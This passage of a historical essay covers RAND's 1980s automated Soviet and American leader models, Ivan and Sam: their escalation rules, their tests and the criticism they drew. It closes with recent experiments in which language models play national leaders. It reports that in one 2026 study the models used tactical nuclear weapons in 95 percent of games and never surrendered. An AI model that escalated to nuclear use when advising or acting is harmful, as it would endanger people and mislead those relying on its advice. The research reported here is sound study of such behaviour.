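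Escalation guidance came next, followed by operational objectives and strategy. The last two needed details that the prototypes mostly lacked, such as how long to mobilise or how many lines of advance to use. The prototypes produced a list of plan names, one for each command, such as "RGCL3" for the Soviet global command. All the names came from the fixed library, because the designers thought inventing a sensible strategy was far beyond the artificial intelligence of the time. They therefore wanted the library to include controversial plans as well as standard ones.

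The model then set the plan's controls, mostly by copying default values. One control gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons when their own plans included it. In the printed example, nobody has this permission until the war reaches demonstrative nuclear use in Europe. Ivan then gives it to his global command and to the commander facing NATO's central front, but not to the European command between them. In an all-out intercontinental war, the intercontinental command has it too. The permission covers only limited use, such as a reply in kind, unless Ivan himself has decided to escalate. Under these settings, a theatre program could order the first Soviet nuclear reply. Davis and colleagues called the settings debatable.

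Finally, a second look-ahead tested the plan, which could fail because the forces it needed were already fighting elsewhere or because the enemy would probably attack during the preparations. If it failed, the model tried other strategies for the same objectives, then other objectives, and only then another level of escalation. If nothing worked, it notified a human operator. The rule-writer had ranked the alternatives beforehand, and the model took the first one that passed instead of searching for the best.

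The rankings could also favor de-escalation. Davis and colleagues describe a cautious version of Ivan whose invasion of Iran has run into an American tripwire force. It looks for a quick conventional victory, but if every look-ahead shows failure, it will probably end the war with partial gains rather than attack Europe or use nuclear weapons.

The designers anticipated the objection that leaders do not reason in such a fixed order. People often respond to patterns, and a decision to escalate is hard to separate from a decision about what to fight for. The designers answered that the steps were separate only in the program, since the analyst who wrote the rules could keep the whole strategy in mind. This is persuasive for situations the analyst had thought through. In others, the only check that the program's decisions belonged to one strategy was the look-ahead, which a bad combination might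 fail. Their stronger answer was that an analyst could change the apparent order. An Ivan whose rules kept him from lowering his objectives until he had tried escalating would behave as though he had chosen his objectives first.

### An exchange reconstructed from the printed rules

Some of the printed rules can be combined into a short exchange between Sam 5 and an Ivan that Davis and colleagues do not name. The exchange is a reconstruction, not the record of a game.

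Sam 5 is fighting a conventional war in Europe and making no progress. The situation elsewhere is bad, and so are its prospects. These conditions match the last line of its decision table, so it orders a demonstrative nuclear strike.

The strike breaks a bound in the Soviet plan, and Ivan wakes. He assesses the war by his own rules and finds progress in the main theatre, good prospects and low risks. His table gives him two choices in order. He first looks for a plan that keeps nuclear use at the demonstrative level, which may include answering American strikes in kind. He considers general tactical nuclear war only if the plans at that level fail their look-aheads. (An earlier version of the table, printed by Shapiro and colleagues, listed both decisions for the same conditions without ranking them.)

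The purpose of Sam 5's strike was to persuade the Soviets to stop. In the lines of Ivan's table that RAND printed, Ivan ends the war only after meeting its own goals. The full table had many more lines, and some may have let Ivan stop for other reasons.

The outcome now depends on which model of the American leader Ivan uses. With Blue 2, the simulated opponent goes no further than demonstrative strikes, and a limited Soviet plan has a fair chance of passing the look-ahead. With Blue 6, the simulated opponent may strike first on a much larger scale. The limited plan then fails, and Ivan may turn to general nuclear use because of a simulated attack that Sam 5 would never have made.

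Ivan K might escalate before a plan fails. RAND did not print his table for this situation, but his guiding principles give him a reason to go beyond demonstrative nuclear use. He would only have to decide whether a larger strike would help his armies.

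## Use, criticism and later history, 1986 to 2026

By April 1986, nobody had used an Ivan or a Sam in an applied study. RAND's staff had demonstrated the prototypes and described them in briefings, but Davis and colleagues acknowledged that the models had not been thoroughly scrutinized. They saw no way to check predictions about a superpower war, so they needed some other measure of success.

### The designers' own tests

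They settled on five questions:

1. Do the programs work? They should be coherent, fast, free of bugs, easy to change and able to explain their decisions.
2. Do the models usually perform as well as experienced human control teams, in the circumstances for which RAND designed them?
3. Do they take account of the variables that people with high-level policy experience consider important?
4. Do human reviewers find the style of decision comfortable and reasonably realistic?
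5. Do the models help analysts to tighten their arguments, find the assumptions that divide them, and notice scenarios far from the standard one?

Davis and colleagues thought the prototypes had already passed the last three. On the first question they were satisfied that the programs worked, though the code was changing too often for rigorous checking. They did not claim a pass on the second, which is the only one that sets the models' performance against that of people. (The introduction to the same report is bolder, and finds preliminary signs of merit on a similar test.)

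The designers' evidence came mainly from several "seminar war games", in which small groups talked through the decisions a superpower crisis might require. Some participants had many years of experience in policy or gaming. The designers also watched several government games. They concluded that the prototypes captured most of the issues people raised, and called this judgement "inherently and unabashedly subjective". They had also found that human teams discussed escalation in a much less sophisticated way than outsiders assumed.

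That is fairly good evidence on the third question. It is weak evidence about decisions, because two leaders can worry about the same things, such as warning and the loyalty of allies, and give opposite orders. The seminar participants also had no experience of running a nuclear war.

Davis and colleagues defended the loose standards by saying that they meant an analyst to sit at the machine and overrule its "occasional model stupidities". They planned stricter experiments for later versions. One would compare the models' decisions with those of human teams. Another would test whether a team decided differently after a model had suggested a move and explained it. The second experiment mattered because RAND also hoped to offer the models as advisers to human players.

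### Putting the Red Agent to work

By June 1988 the Red Agents had been put to use, and Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, described two of the applications to a workshop at the National Defense University in Washington. The first was an assessment of flexible response. Davis argued that the rigour of writing rules could change people's basic perceptions of escalation and de-escalation. The second compared several Soviet strategies for an offensive in Central Europe and found that the choice of strategy was critical to the analysis. Most combat simulations hid that choice in a script-like database. Davis thought the Red Agents had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential".

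The second application concerned theatre commanders' decisions about how to use their armies. It did not require any Ivan to decide on nuclear war, and its finding would hold even if all the Ivans were implausible.

In a longer study, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) asked why a leader might order a large nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. The Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, paid for the work. Analysts usually approached the question by calculating what weapons each side would have left after an exchange. If a side would have a much better ratio of remaining weapons by striking first than by striking second, they said it had an incentive to strike.

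Davis wanted a broader definition, and took stability to be the probability that no first strike occurs over some long period T, such as the next hundred years:

S(T) = 1 − ∫ P(x;T) F(x) dx

Here x is a state of the world, described by variables such as the current level of conflict and the two sides' forces. P(x;T) is the probability density for that state arising during the period, and F(x) is the probability that at least one side strikes first in that state. Nobody could fill in the numbers, and Davis offered the formula only as a notional one. It separates two ways of being safer, having fewer dangerous crises and behaving better in them. It also shows why a small risk in each crisis is not good enough. If every crisis carried a 1 percent chance of a first strike, the chance of at least one first strike in fifty independent crises would be about 40 percent.

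The Ivans and Sams were relevant to F. To find out what might raise F, Davis wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, compared the reasoning in them with psychological research on error, and sorted the results into a tree of possible motives. A leader might conclude that going first was the only chance of survival, however slim, that only a first strike could guarantee the enemy's destruction, or that the final escalation had already begun. Most of these paths involved desperation and fatalism, with little calculation. The psychological research was also discouraging, because people tend to ignore unlikely events, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and see an opponent as purely malevolent.

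This differed considerably from the 1986 prototype. Ivan K's printed rule for rating risks relied partly on how much worse the ratio of intercontinental weapons would be after going second rather than first. Three years later Davis called the ratio of weapons left after an exchange "a poor but common measure". In the new scheme, the disadvantage of going second also included the effects on the country's chance of survival and on its ability to force the enemy to stop. A frightened leader might judge all of these by the worst case.

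Davis recommended better protection for command systems and plans to keep a government functioning under attack. He wanted both superpowers to review doctrines that stressed prompt retaliation and strikes on the enemy's leadership, command systems and missile silos, because an attacker has a better chance of hitting such targets by going first. He also wanted officials to remember that even a successful first strike would not save their own country, because a leader who remembered this would see less to lose by waiting.

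The study used the structure of the models to organise an argument, and Davis described it as "essentially a think piece". He mentioned earlier work, still unpublished, in which the models had generated artificial data on flexible response and on launching missiles while under attack. He wrote that the models sometimes behaved in unrealistic or even silly ways and at other times gave valuable insights. An analyst had to read the reasoning to tell the two apart.

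People often asked Davis whether such a model could advise a president during a real crisis, and he said no. He thought the models belonged in studies and exercises, where they could train a person's judgement beforehand, though a list of key variables might still be useful during a crisis.

### A user's report from Monterey

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, was one of the institutions that installed the RSAS. *Problems in Modeling Navies* (Channell, 1988) assessed version 3.0 for the Navy's Strategic Concepts Branch. Channell presented an early draft at the June workshop where Davis also spoke. The software ran on an ordinary Sun workstation and came with two national leadership models for each side. Users could also write their own war plans in Rand-Abel.

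Channell found the system impressive and thought it had great promise for analysis. Once someone had written the control plans, a full global game took an hour or two. That was faster than RAND had hoped for in 1983, but still slow for the studies its staff had imagined. At that speed, the bare-minimum study of 5,760 games would take one machine eight to sixteen months of continuous running.

The system was weak at modeling the war at sea. To have a carrier group attack a Soviet squadron, a user had to specify the numbers of aircraft and the kinds of weapons. The system treated the whole northeast Atlantic as one area. It extrapolated most anti-submarine warfare from a duel between one American submarine and one Soviet submarine, and weather had almost no effect on finding or striking ships. Channell wrote that in the Mediterranean, an analyst who wanted a semblance of reality had to tell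 each side what to do.

A more serious problem for the automated leaders was that the system gave both sides effectively perfect intelligence. Davis and colleagues had wanted leaders that could misjudge a war because of false reports or lost communications. An Ivan could still be wrong about the American president, because RAND had written those mistakes into its rules. But it could hardly misjudge a naval battle through not knowing where the carriers were, which is one of the most likely causes of error at sea.

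RAND planned to address most of these faults, for example by adding a "naval commander" program that would decide when fleets engaged. It had given priority to nuclear forces and Central Europe, and Channell accepted that a strategy system could not simulate every phase of warfare in full.

Channell mostly describes work with forces and plans, such as deploying the Soviet fleet before the land war or just as it starts, or trying different replies to the first nuclear weapon used at sea. An analyst can script these without an Ivan or a Sam. RAND did expect some people to run the automated leaders, since the preface to a RAND note on crisis planning lists users of the National Command Level models among the intended readers. The note drew on a game that the Joint Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency attended, but that game had human players.

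### Objections and replies

*Jane's Defence Weekly* ran an article about the automated leaders on 6 February 1988. RAND published a response, *Sam and Ivan*, which gave information about the system.

RAND gave practical reasons for using automated players, chiefly speed, control and reasoning that others could inspect. In 1986 Davis and colleagues added that a sponsor who wanted to confront an American team with a particular kind of Soviet behaviour needed a Red player that behaved the same way every time. A popular story holds that RAND turned to machines because human players would not cross the nuclear threshold. This has some basis in Davis and Stan's remark about reluctant players, but they expected plausible automated leaders to be reluctant too.

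*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political-military games in the 1950s, describes differences among the human players: social scientists showed restraint with nuclear weapons, while mathematicians were quick to launch them. If restraint depended that much on who was playing, a sponsor who only wanted more nuclear wars in its games could have invited different players.

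A more serious objection, from ordinary military prudence, was that planners should prepare for what an enemy can do, because intentions are hard to know and can change overnight. A force designed around a cautious Ivan would be a disaster if the real leader turned out to be reckless. Davis and colleagues agreed that capabilities were the right thing to study for many purposes, but argued that a government that always assumes the worst can paralyse itself, while one that assumes too little can suffer as Stalin did in 1941, when he misread Hitler's intentions. They added that an analyst who declines to model the enemy's behaviour has still assumed something about it, without writing the assumption down. This reply justifies modelling several Ivans, but doesn't help planners decide how much money to spend preparing for each.

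Others might doubt that leaders behave consistently enough to model. A war involves many decisions, each of which could go several ways, so a faithful model might need a large random element in every rule. The designers replied that a reasonably stable and rational leadership would show patterns across its decisions, and they called this "an article of faith". They also wanted to be able to build incompetent leaders, and their list of common failings included persisting with a losing strategy, being overwhelmed by information, and expecting a surprise attack because the country had suffered one before. A rule-writer can give an Ivan any of these failings, but has to choose them in advance. Rules for panic that changes a leader's character halfway through a war are harder to write, and Davis conceded in 1989 that political leaders' peacetime attributes might not survive the stress of a nuclear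 crisis.

Another danger was learning false lessons. A player may remember a vivid game as if it had happened, and a computer's output can look more authoritative than it is. Davis answered with a passage from Thomas Schelling, who had written about the same problem in human games. Schelling pointed out that real crises are also unique, and that people overlearn from those too. A game can at least be repeated with changes. An idea from a game should be treated like an idea from a novel. It may be good, but the fact that it happened in the story is no evidence for it.

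Schelling's defence works for a system that people use to find ideas, but RAND built the leaders mainly to help assess alternative forces and strategies. If one missile programme does better than another in most games, the result shows only how the programmes perform against those Ivans, unless the Ivans resemble the Soviet leadership in the ways that matter. An analyst can reduce the problem by checking whether the same programme wins against every available Ivan, but that helps only if the Ivans are varied enough, which was the issue in the dispute over Ivan K.

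### After the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, whose government the Ivans represented, dissolved in 1991. In the 1990s RAND replaced the RSAS with the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, which simulates regional wars, including the movement of forces to a theatre and the fighting there.

Combat models also drew criticism. Iraq's army in Kuwait collapsed quickly in 1991, and the Defense Department's quantitative models had forecast the war relatively poorly, according to the Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies historical combat. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had forecast it better. Davis and Donald Blumenthal, both at RAND, called the wider weakness of such models the "base of sand" problem. The problem also applied to the automated leaders. An Ivan's assessment of a war depended on front lines and losses that a combat model had calculated, so an error in the combat model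 could change a decision about nuclear weapons even if every rule in the Ivan was sound.

### Language models as leaders

Davis returned to the subject with Paul Bracken, a Yale scholar who had reviewed the 1986 report on Ivan K and Sam 5. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022), they argued that AI should help players, and the automated agents in simulations, to understand how an adversary might see a conflict, including one with mistaken impressions. Red's Blue had been an early attempt at this. Davis and Bracken also wanted such systems to account for the possibility that escalation could end in a catastrophe without a winner, and that some wars might still have meaningful winners and losers.

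By then large language models were becoming available. These programs learn from vast quantities of text to produce text of their own, so they can play a national leader without anybody writing rules for that leader. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a proof of concept from IQT, an investment firm with close ties to the CIA. Language models in Snow Globe can play allies or adversaries, advise human players, introduce new events and evaluate the outcome. The platform can also run many fully automated games in a row. RAND had wanted nearly all of this in the 1980s. Snow Globe's games are open-ended, however, whereas RAND's agents could only choose from prewritten plans.

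In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment in which language models played the opposing leaders in nuclear crises. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models chose their moves from an escalation ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly, though some temporarily reduced the level of violence.

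An article in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence publication, objected that games like these produce data about the models, not about people. That three programs, given a particular set of instructions, readily used nuclear weapons in twenty-one games does not show that a president would. Payne partly agreed, writing that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. For nuclear war, those patterns are as scarce as they were in 1986. The objection has less force if the question is how the models themselves behave, which matters to any government considering taking their advice.

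The same objection applies to Ivan and Sam, whose games were data about the beliefs of the people who wrote the rules. RAND's designers could accept this because those beliefs were written down. If Ivan K escalated, an analyst could find the responsible line in a decision table and argue with whoever had written it. Payne's models also produced about 780,000 words of reasons for their moves, but no specialist had written a rule behind each move. A critic who disliked a move could change the instructions or try another model, but had no line in a table to correct.
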